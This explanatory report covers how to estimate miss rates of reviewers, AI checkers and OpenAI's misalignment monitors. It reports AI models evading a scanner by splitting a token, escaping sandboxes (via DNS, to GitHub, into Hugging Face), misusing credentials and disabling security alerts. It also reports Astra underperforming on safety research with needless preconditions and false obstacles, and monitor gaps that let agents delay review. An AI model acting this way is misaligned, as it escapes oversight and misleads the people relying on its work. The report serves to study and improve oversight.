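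A random sample of the cleared items is likely to miss rare problems. If the cleared items include 10 examples of a particular kind of problem, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none (0.95^10). If there is only one example, the chance of missing it is 95%, however much harm it does.

The company also has to decide what counts as one item in the sample. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an authentication token, so the agent split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran. The agent described this openly in its written reasoning, but a reviewer who saw only one randomly drawn command might reasonably have cleared it. For agents that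 work for hours or days, a sampled item should probably be a long stretch of work.

### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI samples cleared activity in this way to look for misbehaviour by its own models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Layer 0 uses activation probes, lightweight classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI designed them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant some false alarms. In Layer 1, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent in Layer 2 reconstructs the events. For sensitive workloads, Layer 3 then compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

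OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what OpenAI expects. A random sample suits that purpose because nobody has to guess what the unknown kinds look like.

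Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip Layer 0 and go straight to Layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Because these workloads skip Layer 0, the 5% sample provides no information about their misses, and any misses come from Layer 1 or later. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, and those audits could in principle find some of these misses.

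For the rest of the traffic, the sample measures the probes against the AI reviewer. A problem that both miss counts as correctly cleared, so the number of misses needs the same correction as the 7 in the example, which requires knowing the reviewer's recall. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't do the calculation.

Sampling also can't find problems in activity that the monitor never received. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, attacked an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed. The monitor did not check when an agent condensed its earlier work to free up memory. It also ran only when the agent returned control to the user, so an agent could delay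 review indefinitely by continuing to work.

Gaps like these can matter as much as errors in the sample. If the million items in the example were only 90% of all traffic, and the other 111,000 had problems at the same rate, the monitor would have missed about 78 more problems and its recall would be 72%.

METR and Redwood called their exercise a pilot, and OpenAI could redact what it considered confidential. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has fixed most of the weaknesses the two groups found and is still working on one. OpenAI now checks frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its work, and is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

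The worst known gap in monitoring came in July 2026, when agents running an internal OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. By November it was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including all internal deployments that use tools.

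### Counting flaws that surface later

Software companies have long judged their checking by what users find afterwards. Defect removal efficiency is the share of known defects that a company found before release:

efficiency = found before release / (found before release + found after release)

Companies commonly count the flaws that users report in the first 90 days. If a pump's maker finds 190 flaws before release and hospitals report 10 more in that time, the maker's efficiency, or the share of known flaws it found before release, is 190/200, or 95%. If hospitals report another 15 over the next three years, it drops to 190/215, or 88%. Late reports can only lower the figure, so an early figure is usually too high. If hospitals never used the pump, they would have no flaws to report and the figure would be 100%. Hospitals also have to connect a harm to the pump before they can report the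 flaw, and when a very ill patient receives too much of a drug, staff may blame the illness.

The maker can adapt the formula to a single checker. Suppose a design review found 120 of the 190 flaws, later testing found the other 70, and hospitals found 10 more. The review found 60% of the 200 known flaws. But if programmers introduced 40 of the 70 flaws after the review, the reviewers could not have found them. The fair figure is 120/160, or 75%, assuming that the 10 flaws hospitals found were present at the time of the review. The maker can make this correction only if it records when each flaw entered the design as well as when somebody found it.

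An AI company can similarly estimate a monitor's recall from staff reports. If employees report 40 cases of misbehaviour by an agent, and the monitor had already flagged 30 of them, that suggests a recall of 75%. This is capture-recapture with the staff as the second reviewer, and it has the same weakness. People notice deleted files more readily than a plausible but invented result, and a monitor may well do the same, in which case 75% is too high. The estimate can also be too low if employees don't bother to report problems the monitor has already flagged, because most of what they do report will then be its misses. The company should ask staff to report everything and record whether they had seen an alert first.

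Users' responses are another source of evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from these responses. Nobody has to define the failure beforehand, which is an advantage over a fixed list of tests. However, the method can miss successful deception, because deceived users have no reason to complain.

A period without alerts is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. A failure that happens on average once every 100 days has about a 74% chance of not happening in a given month, so even a monitor that catches it every time would probably raise no alert for it that month. Some failures also reduce the chance of an alert. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send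 Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

AI developers have less time to wait for late reports than makers of medical pumps. OpenAI warns that evidence that gave confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Three years of user reports would describe a model that the company had probably long since replaced.

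### Replaying known incidents

A company can also test whether its current monitor would have caught a past incident. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face break-in by running its strengthened monitors on the agents' recorded behaviour. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given responders enough time to stop them.

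Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the test itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. Even taken at face value, the result is one catch in one attempt, which by the arithmetic of planted-flaw trials is consistent with a miss rate of up to 95% for incidents of this kind. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the catch is not very surprising, though a miss would have been alarming.

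An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. Because of false alarms, OpenAI can't keep paging on around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic, and alerts from other traffic page people only during working hours, so an alert raised at the start of a weekend can wait until Monday. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

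The monitors also caught a live escape in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet through DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody knew about the escape beforehand. But a company can't calculate recall from hits like this one alone.

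A different kind of replay lets the model act again. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it misbehaved, and built a monitor that follows the whole course of its work. It then re-ran the model in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. In one of those misses, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and only a timeout kept the command from running.

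Re-running the model makes the test more realistic but harder to score. OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environment. If it behaves well on the second attempt, the monitor has nothing to catch, so the run should count as neither a hit nor a miss.

Replays are useful for comparing monitors because every monitor can be tested on the same cases. OpenAI used recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and found that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from a prompt optimised for Sol.

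None of this gives a miss rate for new kinds of incident. Like the pump maker's records of past flaws, a replay set contains only what somebody has noticed. Even a monitor that catches every incident in the set could miss all incidents of a kind that isn't in it. Developers also study the known incidents when improving the monitor, so its score on them rises faster than its ability to catch anything else.

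The long-running model shows how a new kind of flaw can appear. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, so a replay of their incidents could not have included this one. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured it either.

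OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in later use. This is evidence that training against old failures improves the model, but it does not measure how many new failures the model's monitor would miss.

OpenAI also looks for failures before they occur in ordinary use. It gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. OpenAI reports that such audits have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An audit can reveal a kind of failure that no sample or incident record contains, and OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would catch it. But because the auditor changes the task after each attempt until something goes wrong, the number of failures it finds doesn't show how often they happen in real work.

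## How well people and AI models find errors in reasoning and design

Most evidence on how well people check reasoning comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in a document and counted how many the reviewers reported. Medical journals ran some of the earliest, and their reviewers did badly.

### Journal reviewers and programmers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the British Medical Journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight on average, a recall of about 25%. It made no difference whether reviewers knew who had written the paper or had to sign their reports.

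Ten years later the results were little better. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 of the journal's reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of 29% to 33%. Some reviewers received training during the study, but it had only a small effect.

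These figures probably understate what the reviewers could have found. An editor wants to know whether to publish, so a reviewer who has found one fatal error has little reason to look for the other eight. But stopping early doesn't explain every missed error. The error reviewers reported most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest, who had found no fatal error to make them stop. A pump maker that asks for a list of every flaw might get higher recall from the same people, though these trials can't show how much higher.

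Experienced programmers did about as well on a much smaller document. Myers (1978), in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, gave 59 professionals a short program with 15 known errors, and on average they found about a third. The number found varied greatly from person to person. Reading the code worked about as well as running it, and pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings did best.

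Inspecting a requirements document is closer to checking a design. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students inspect two such documents in teams of three. Some students used no set method and some used a checklist. Others followed a procedure for finding one class of fault while their teammates looked for different classes. The students assigned one class found more faults in total, and did no worse than the others on faults outside that class. Students with a checklist did no better than those with no method. Team meetings didn't help either. The teams noticed some new faults in the meetings, but omitted from the final list about as many that one member had already found.

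### Fallacies in published safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) read published safety arguments looking for fallacies, and found enough to help them build *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Their list includes arguing from ignorance (treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety), relying on too small a sample, and leaving out key evidence. The documents were finished, so their writers and any reviewers had left these fallacies in. Like any study of real safety cases, this one can't measure recall, the share of all fallacies that its readers found, because nobody planted the errors and the total is unknown.

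Errors in safety cases are hard to find partly because the documents are so large. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, cite a safety case for air traffic control that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers may first have to find the argument in all this material, and some comment on the presentation instead of the reasoning.

### AI models and the missing step

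AI critics were at first used mostly on code. In 2024, OpenAI reported that CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, though it also invented some. Newer studies test general-purpose models on several kinds of error separately, which is more useful for writing a safety case.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave people and models the same flawed explanations. They took 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, and had the model GPT-4V explain step by step whether the behaviour shown was acceptable. After checking that the explanations were sound, they left some unchanged and damaged the others by removing a step the conclusion needed, inserting a contradiction, or making up a detail. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in about 96% of the damaged explanations. Each of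 800 paid participants then read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

Participants said yes to 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also said yes to 15.5% of the sound explanations. Since nobody had to point to the error, some of the 39% must be people who objected to something else. If a share d of readers really noticed the omission, and 15.5% of the others said yes anyway, then

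d + 0.155 × (1 − d) = 0.394

which makes d about 0.28. The same correction lowers the figure for contradictions only to 0.63.

Six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open-weight models) did the same task but also had to name the kind of error. They found 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the invented details, and 30% to 68% of the omissions.

A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text, but has to know what should be there to notice an omission. Park and colleagues also concede that some of their omissions may have looked like steps too obvious to mention, in which case it was reasonable for a participant to say there was no error. Safety arguments leave out obvious steps too, so a maker planting omissions would need to pick ones that clearly matter.

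Running an AI checker repeatedly helps less than one might hope. Park and colleagues gave a checker 50 explanations containing contradictions and 50 containing omissions, and ran it five times on each. It recognised the contradictions every time but caught omissions in only 28.4% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, five of them would have caught about 81% of the omissions (1 − 0.716⁵), but the checker caught only 42% at least once.

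The wording of the request matters much more. With a generic question about errors, recall for omissions was 31%. With a prompt that listed the kinds of error to look for, it was 79%, and the checker wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised recall to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. (Park and colleagues attribute their main results for the six models to the generic question in one place and to the list in another, so it isn't clear how much a better prompt would improve them.)

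The prompt with the list seems well worth using, as a narrow assignment was for the students inspecting requirements. Moving from the list to the targeted prompt is more doubtful. In a safety argument with 10 omissions and 190 sound steps, it would find about one more omission and raise 57 more false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if that omission is the missing valve.

Omissions were also the most common error in explanations that the six models wrote without any tampering. GPT-5.2 classified the errors, and two people agreed with it on 92% of a sample. If safety arguments have a similar mix of errors, a trial like the pump maker's, in which omissions are a fifth of the planted flaws, gives omissions too little weight.

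Readers who missed an error agreed with the conclusion about as much as readers of sound explanations did. Participants also flagged explanations less often when they were written in a confident style, as safety cases tend to be. They flagged 40% of explanations that used words like "clearly" and "without doubt", compared with 50% of those that used words like "might" and "perhaps".

### Turning a gap into a mismatch

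A reviewer can also check that the conclusion is right and skip the reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky in software security. In its example, a language model correctly reported that a program used memory after freeing it, but blamed the wrong line. A comment beside one function said that it removed an entry. The model took this to mean that the function freed the entry's memory, but the function only took the entry out of an index. An AI judge accepted the explanation because of the same comment. An engineer who followed the explanation would have changed code that already worked.

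To measure AI judges, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write its analyses as records with fixed fields for the analyzed program's pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), every operation on them, the order of events, and the verdict. Another program then damaged nearly 2,800 copies of these records in known ways. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large judged the damaged copies.

GPT-4.1 caught 86% to 100% of cases where the damage was a verdict that contradicted the findings, depending on the type of bug under analysis. It caught 10% to 44% of cases where the damage was to the sequence of events, such as a dropped step. DeepSeek-V3 caught 63% to 79% of the damaged sequences, but it also reported sequence damage in 19% to 35% of the records that had been damaged in some other way.

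Mistral Large caught nearly all of the missing steps, with almost no false alarms, which suggests that a model can be good at noticing gaps. But it also reported missing steps in 97% of the ordinary prose explanations it judged, so its score may partly reflect a general tendency to report missing steps.

Hu and colleagues' own tool, VERA, makes most of its checks with fixed rules. It compares the list of operations in one field with the sequence of events in another, and reports any operation that the sequence skips. According to the results table, this check caught 59% to 71% of the damaged sequences with no false alarms, though the paper's text gives 91.5%. The abstract's claim that VERA exposes 87% of the errors missed by a free-form AI judge is weaker than it sounds, because it counts every VERA flag as a true error.

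The method is more interesting than the scores because it makes an omission show up as a contradiction. A pump maker could do the same by requiring a list of every state the pump can be in, then a safety argument for each state. If "motor stopped, line open" is on the list but has no argument, a simple program can report it. VERA can also check its list of operations against the source code. The pump maker has no equivalent check for its list of states, so a state that nobody thought of will be missing from both the list and the arguments, and the program will find no mismatch.

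### A cheap check on the algebra

A program can check some steps without a judge. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check a language model's algebra while the model is still writing. Their program picks out each equation, substitutes numbers for the variables, and tests whether the two sides are equal. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If the sides differ, the program stops the model, adds a note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue.

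The test used 2,700 problems with known answers, each run five times on three open-weight models. Without corrections, the checker found at least one bad equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. With corrections, the share of right answers rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The range of 22% to 72% is the share of wrong answers that contain some bad equation. It isn't recall in the usual sense, because that equation may not be the mistake that made the answer wrong. The checker also flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% were wrong, so at least 15% of all its answers were flagged but right. Some of those flags will have been false alarms, and others will have been real slips that the model later corrected or that didn't affect the result.

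The checker tests each equation separately, without using the problem statement, so it misses misread questions, bad strategies and false premises. If a dose calculation uses the wrong patient's weight but multiplies correctly, every line passes. In a safety case, this kind of checker is an easy way to catch arithmetic slips, but a clean report from it supports only the claim that the arithmetic is right.

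### Who tests the program

AI agents now often write both a program and its tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured what such tests miss. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services five times each from written specifications and wrote tests for them. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first copy's conversation or tests, then wrote its own, first from the specification alone and later with access to the code. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

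In a comparison that Sion and April had registered in advance, the builder's tests caught 85% of the faults and the second copy's caught 95%. The second copy's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and the two did equally well on 34. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split.

Every program the builder wrote passed the researchers' hidden tests, so the weakness was in the builder's own tests. For example, one service had to recognise repeated payment requests so that no user paid twice. The builder correctly made the program remember requests for each user, but never tested this. A planted fault made the program remember requests only for the current login session, so a user who logged in again could pay twice. The builder's tests missed this fault every time. A builder tests the behaviour it has in mind, so its tests can omit other behaviour that the code handles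 correctly.

The second copy also produced better questions. Working from the specification alone, it reported at least one ambiguity in 91% of its runs. The researchers had left some of these ambiguities in on purpose. These questions may be more useful for a safety case than the extra 10 points of recall, because a planted-fault trial doesn't measure ambiguity in the requirements.

GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, did no better than the builder. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they can't tell whether this was because the verifier came from another company or because it was a weaker tester. Every Claude-only arrangement also missed the same fault in one service in every run.

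The most instructive error was in the researchers' own test harness, which ran every test without its arguments, so 282 sound tests failed on every program, including correct ones. With these failures counted, the second copy's tests would have blocked a correct program from release in 14 cases out of 15. After the fix, the number fell to 8, mostly because of tests that demanded behaviour the specification didn't settle. The detection figures come from before the fix, which helped the second copy slightly. The builder helped expose the defect by refusing to change correct code and explaining that the tests had been called without their arguments.

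### AI reviewers of safety cases

Studies in which AI models review safety cases have so far measured something other than how many flaws the models find. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into prompts and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models sometimes made up problems or gave advice too general to use, and Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews. None of the three scores depends on how many flaws a review missed, so a review can score well and still overlook a critical hazard.

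Other researchers have asked models for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in an argument. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined 171 defeaters that an earlier study had generated for two real safety cases, for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One of the CERN defeaters is that the case relies entirely on a single system to detect stray particles. Two safety experts had rated whether each defeater identified what was wrong, where and why, giving each part 0, 1 or 2 points.

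The experts often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts agreed 56% of the time on why a doubt about the cruise control mattered. But each expert gave most defeaters full marks, so random ratings in the same proportions would have agreed 57% of the time, and kappa was about −0.02. The highest kappa was 0.44, for where the cruise control case was vulnerable.

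Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training a classifier to rate defeaters automatically. Its ratings will be consistent, but because it learned from the experts' ratings, it can't show which expert was right. It also can't rate defeaters the model never produced. To measure recall, someone would have to damage a safety case on purpose and check whether the model's defeaters identified the damage, as the pump's maker did with its 60 flaws. If two experts can't agree on whether a defeater is well explained, scoring near misses in such a trial would take a lot of care.

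### What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof assistant such as Lean contains a small program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its miss rate for invalid steps is as close to zero as any checker's is likely to get. A proof about the pump's software can also cover every rate a nurse might enter, while a test can try only some of them.

But a person has to write the theorem, and it may not cover every hazard. Suppose the pump's maker proves that, for every rate a nurse can enter, the running motor never pushes the drug faster than that rate, and the kernel accepts the proof. The drug can still flow through under gravity when the motor is stopped, because the theorem only covers a running motor. The nurse may also have entered ten times the prescribed rate, and the theorem doesn't cover whether the entered rate is correct.

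A theorem can be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that a pump is in a low-dose mode with a limit of 50 ml an hour, and also that the rate is above 100, no possible state of the pump meets both assumptions. Any conclusion then follows validly, including that the pump is safe. In a formal model with hundreds of assumptions, a contradiction like this can be hard to spot.

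The problem gets worse when a language model writes the theorem as well as the proof. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, a single-author preprint, points out that the kernel then checks the proof's steps, but readers must trust the model for the statement and the cases it covers. Yin also distinguishes showing that an answer is correct from showing that no answer is missing. Substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't show that −2 is one too. In one of Yin's experiments, the model being checked gave the wrong subproblems to a checker that had passed all 42 of its test cases. The checker could answer those subproblems correctly without showing whether the original problem had been solved.

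The maker can test a theorem by deliberately breaking the design and checking whether the proof still goes through. If the proof still works for a pump without the valve that stops gravity flow, the theorem doesn't depend on the valve and can't be evidence that gravity flow is under control. This test finds gaps only for hazards the engineers already know about. Still, a reviewer who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read the proof. This helps as long as someone uses the time saved to read the theorem and its assumptions, which are usually much shorter.

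### Astra and the work it didn't do

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had been unhelpful on safety research in odd ways. Researchers had noticed since August that it added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, in most of these sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors for misalignment did not flag the behaviour.

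OpenAI then built paired coding tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese technology news report. The two versions of each task used technically identical code, but different names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

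Open refusals and stated decisions to hold back explained little of the 6-percentage-point gap. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 after it also excluded runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a decision to hold back. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor looking for a stated intention to withhold help would therefore have missed most of the lost work, while one that flagged every brief doubt would also have flagged many runs with nothing else wrong.

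OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. It thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution, because some of this research involves attacking models or training them to evade monitors, and telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI can't rule out motives that never appeared in Astra's written reasoning. For someone relying on the work, the motive matters less than the fact that Astra presented partial work as complete.

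A monitor can learn little from a single session, because a model that deliberately finishes only a tenth of a difficult task looks much like one that found the task difficult. The shortfall shows up only when somebody compares many matched pairs. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted a warning from Astra's system card, OpenAI's published safety assessment of the model. If Astra tried to underperform covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it." The problem may persist in newer models. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the two newer models were more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

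The finding also affects how far a measured recall can be trusted. OpenAI tested coding, and nobody has shown that Astra reviews safety arguments less thoroughly than other documents. But if an AI reviewer's recall fell in the same proportion, from 16 to 10, a reviewer with 80% recall on neutral material would have 50% on safety work. A maker can guard against this by planting its flaws in documents that look exactly like the ones the reviewer will see, including the word "safety" on the cover.

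### Recall by kind of error

Three groups of rows in the table below share their test material: people and AI models on moral explanations, the three judges of code analysis, and the two sets of tests for the web services. On the moral explanations, though, people answered yes or no, while the models had to name the kind of error. For the three judges of code analysis, the omissions column also includes extra or misplaced steps, and the ranges cover five types of bug. Outside these groups, the test material and the rules for what counts as finding an error differ from row to row, so a higher figure doesn't mean a better checker.

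| Checker and work | Omissions | Contradictions | Invented or unsupported claims | All kinds together | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, moral explanations (Park and colleagues) | 39% | 69% | 66% | | Six AI models, roughly |
| Six AI models, moral explanations (Park and colleagues) | 30–68% | 70–94% | 50–88% | | People, roughly |
| GPT-4.1, code analysis (Hu and colleagues) | 10–44% | 86–100% | 25–47% | | DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large |
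| DeepSeek-V3, code analysis (Hu and colleagues) | 63–79% | 75–94% | 32–61% | | GPT-4.1, Mistral Large |
| Mistral Large, code analysis (Hu and colleagues) | 94–100% | 89–100% | 90–100% | | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Journal reviewers, one altered paper (Godlee and colleagues) | | | | 25% | Not comparable |
| Journal reviewers, major errors in three papers (Schroter and colleagues) | | | | 29–33% | Not comparable |
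| Programmers, one short program (Myers) | | | | About 33% | Not comparable |
| Builder's own tests, three services (Sion and April) | | | | 85% | Second copy's tests |
| Second copy's tests, three services (Sion and April) | | | | 95% | Builder's own tests |
| Algebra checker, mathematics problems (Elimelech and colleagues) | | | | 22–72% of wrong answers | Not a recall |

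## From a miss rate to the risk that remains

How much harm the pump can still do after review depends as much on how many flaws the design had beforehand, and what each could do to a patient, as on the reviewer's recall. Suppose two makers use the same reviewer, with a recall of 0.80. The first maker's designs have one flaw on average and the second's have 20. After review and repair, the first maker's designs have 0.2 flaws left on average and the second's have 4. But the first maker's pump is still more dangerous if its flaws can kill and the second's are misspelt words on the display.

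### Bayes' rule for a clean report

If 300 of 1,000 pump designs contain one critical flaw (one that could kill a patient) and the other 700 contain none, a reviewer with a recall of 0.80 finds the flaw in 240 of the 300 and misses it in 60. The reviewer raises no false alarms, so it also passes all 700 sound designs. It therefore issues 760 clean reports, 60 of them for flawed designs, so a clean report reduces the chance of a critical flaw from 30% to 7.9% (60/760).

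This is Bayes' rule. If p is the chance of a critical flaw before the review (the prior) and r is the reviewer's recall, then

P(flaw | clean report) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The rule is easier to remember in terms of odds. The odds of a flaw after a clean report are the odds before it multiplied by the miss rate. Here the odds were 3 to 7, and multiplying by 0.2 makes them 0.6 to 7.

If half of the real flaws are omissions, the reviewer's recall is 0.625. It then misses 112.5 of the 300 flaws on average, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 112.5/812.5, or 13.8%. The prior can make a larger difference than that:

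| Chance of a critical flaw before review | After a clean report, recall 0.80 | After a clean report, recall 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 13.8% |
| 60% | 23.1% | 36.0% |

The 20% miss rate generally differs from the chance that a design with a clean report is flawed. With this reviewer, the two are equal only if about 56% of designs are flawed to begin with.

The same calculation works for tests of a program. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, define testability as the probability that a program will fail a test if it contains a fault. Even with a testability of 0.01, a faulty program would pass 300 independent tests only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Passing them all would therefore reduce the odds of a fault to about a twentieth of what they were.

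This form of Bayes' rule applies to a reviewer's first reading. The pump's maker gets its clean report only after several rounds of repair, and by then the reviewer has read most of the design. If the reviewer always reacts to the same step in the same way, it will miss the same flaws on the last reading that it missed on the first. The final clean report shows that the repairs satisfied the reviewer, but it adds almost no evidence about the flaws the reviewer never noticed.

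### Several flaws

Most designs have more than one flaw, so the maker also needs to estimate how many remain. If each flaw has the same chance of getting past the reviewer, then

expected flaws remaining = expected flaws present × miss rate

A design expected to have 10 flaws will have 2 left on average at a recall of 0.80, or 3.75 at 0.625, assuming the maker repairs everything the reviewer finds and adds no new flaws. If the reviewer tends to miss flaws in groups, very good and very bad results become more common, but the average stays the same.

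Working the sum out by class shows what the remaining flaws are. If the 10 flaws are 5 omissions and 5 other errors, the reviewer's trial results give

5 × 8/12 + 5 × 4/48 = 3.33 + 0.42 = 3.75

Omissions made up half of the flaws before the review and make up almost nine-tenths of those that remain. If omissions are also the more dangerous kind of flaw, the review has reduced the risk by a smaller proportion than the number of flaws.

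The reviewer's findings can also change the estimate of how many flaws there were. Suppose the maker's designs have 5 flaws on average, so that with a recall of 0.80 the average number remaining is 1. If the maker's designs all come from the same careful process and differ only by chance (a Poisson distribution), the estimate stays at 1 whatever the reviewer finds. But if some teams are much better than others, a long list of findings suggests a poor design with more flaws still in it. In one simple model of such variation, in which the number of flaws follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 5, the expected number remaining after the reviewer has found k flaws is

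0.2 × (k + 1)

This gives 0.2 after a clean first report, 1 after four findings and 2 after nine. In this model, a design whose maker has repaired nine flaws probably has more left than one whose reviewer found none, even though the maker who made the repairs may feel safer.

### From flaws to harm

A flaw causes harm only when something triggers it. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, writes the chance that software fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act, as a product:

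P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

"Imperfect" here means the software has at least one critical fault. Suppose the pump's software has a 7.9% chance of being imperfect, and that imperfect software would cause an overdose in one infusion out of 10,000. The risk is then 7.9 overdoses per million infusions.

That average can be misleading when every pump has the same design. Over 100,000 infusions it predicts 0.79 overdoses, which sounds as though hospitals should expect roughly one. In fact there is a 92.1% chance that the design is sound and nobody receives an overdose, and a 7.9% chance that it is flawed and about ten people do. Treating each infusion as a separate gamble would put the chance of at least one overdose at 55%. Rushby gives the correct formula for the chance of getting through n demands without failure:

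P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − P(imperfect)) + P(imperfect) × (1 − P(failure | imperfect))ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't. A good chance of perfection can therefore protect a whole fleet for its lifetime, which a low failure rate alone can't do.

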